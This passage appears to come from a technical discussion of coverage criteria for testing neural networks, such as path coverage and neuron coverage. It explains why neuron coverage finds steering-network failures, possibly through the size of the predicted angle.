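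In the experiment that replaced ordinary images with failing ones, path coverage rose more steadily than the older criteria. Xie and colleagues also report that it tracked how evenly a suite's predictions were spread over the classes. On suites of 100 images, the average correlation was about 0.6 for both versions of path coverage and between −0.10 and 0.07 for NC. The definition of path coverage almost guarantees this relationship because each class has its own buckets. With ten classes, a suite whose images are all assigned to the same one can cover at most a tenth of the buckets.

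Xie and colleagues distinguish failures that follow an unknown path from failures that follow a familiar but incorrect one, such as a dog that the network processes as a typical cat. Path coverage might detect an unknown path, but a familiar path to the wrong answer looks like an ordinary correct prediction, as with input Q and the associated errors of language models. These experiments did not compare path coverage or DeepFault's suspiciousness with output uncertainty, so it is unknown whether either measure would help a tester who already ranks inputs by confidence.

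### The steering result

In steering networks, ranking images by neuron coverage (NC) found far more failures than random choice, and any explanation of why coverage does poorly elsewhere has to fit this result. Steering networks also have neurons with thresholds, and nothing suggests that their features are less spread out, so these two defects can't be enough to make NC useless. Adversarial validation doesn't explain the result either, because NC also beat random choice on average on unaltered road images.

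The decision boundary is a more promising explanation, because a regression network doesn't have one. Suppose all the activations in the last inner layer double. In the two-neuron classifier, the logit difference also doubles, so the class stays the same and the network becomes more confident. In a regression network with no constant in its last layer, the predicted steering angle doubles. The overall strength of the activations can therefore directly cause a steering error. In classification, it may not change the answer, and strong activations may even accompany correct answers. The film reviews that activated the most neurons, for example, were unusually likely to be classified correctly.

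Whether a steering error counts as a failure also depends on the size of the angle. If a network's predictions are 50 per cent too large, it predicts 15 degrees where 10 is correct and 45 where 30 is correct. With a tolerance of 10 degrees, only the error on the sharper bend counts as a failure. If sharp bends activate more neurons, NC would find such failures without measuring how much of the network's logic a test has exercised. This conjecture is easy to test. If it is correct, ranking the images by the size of the predicted angle alone should find about as many failures as NC does.
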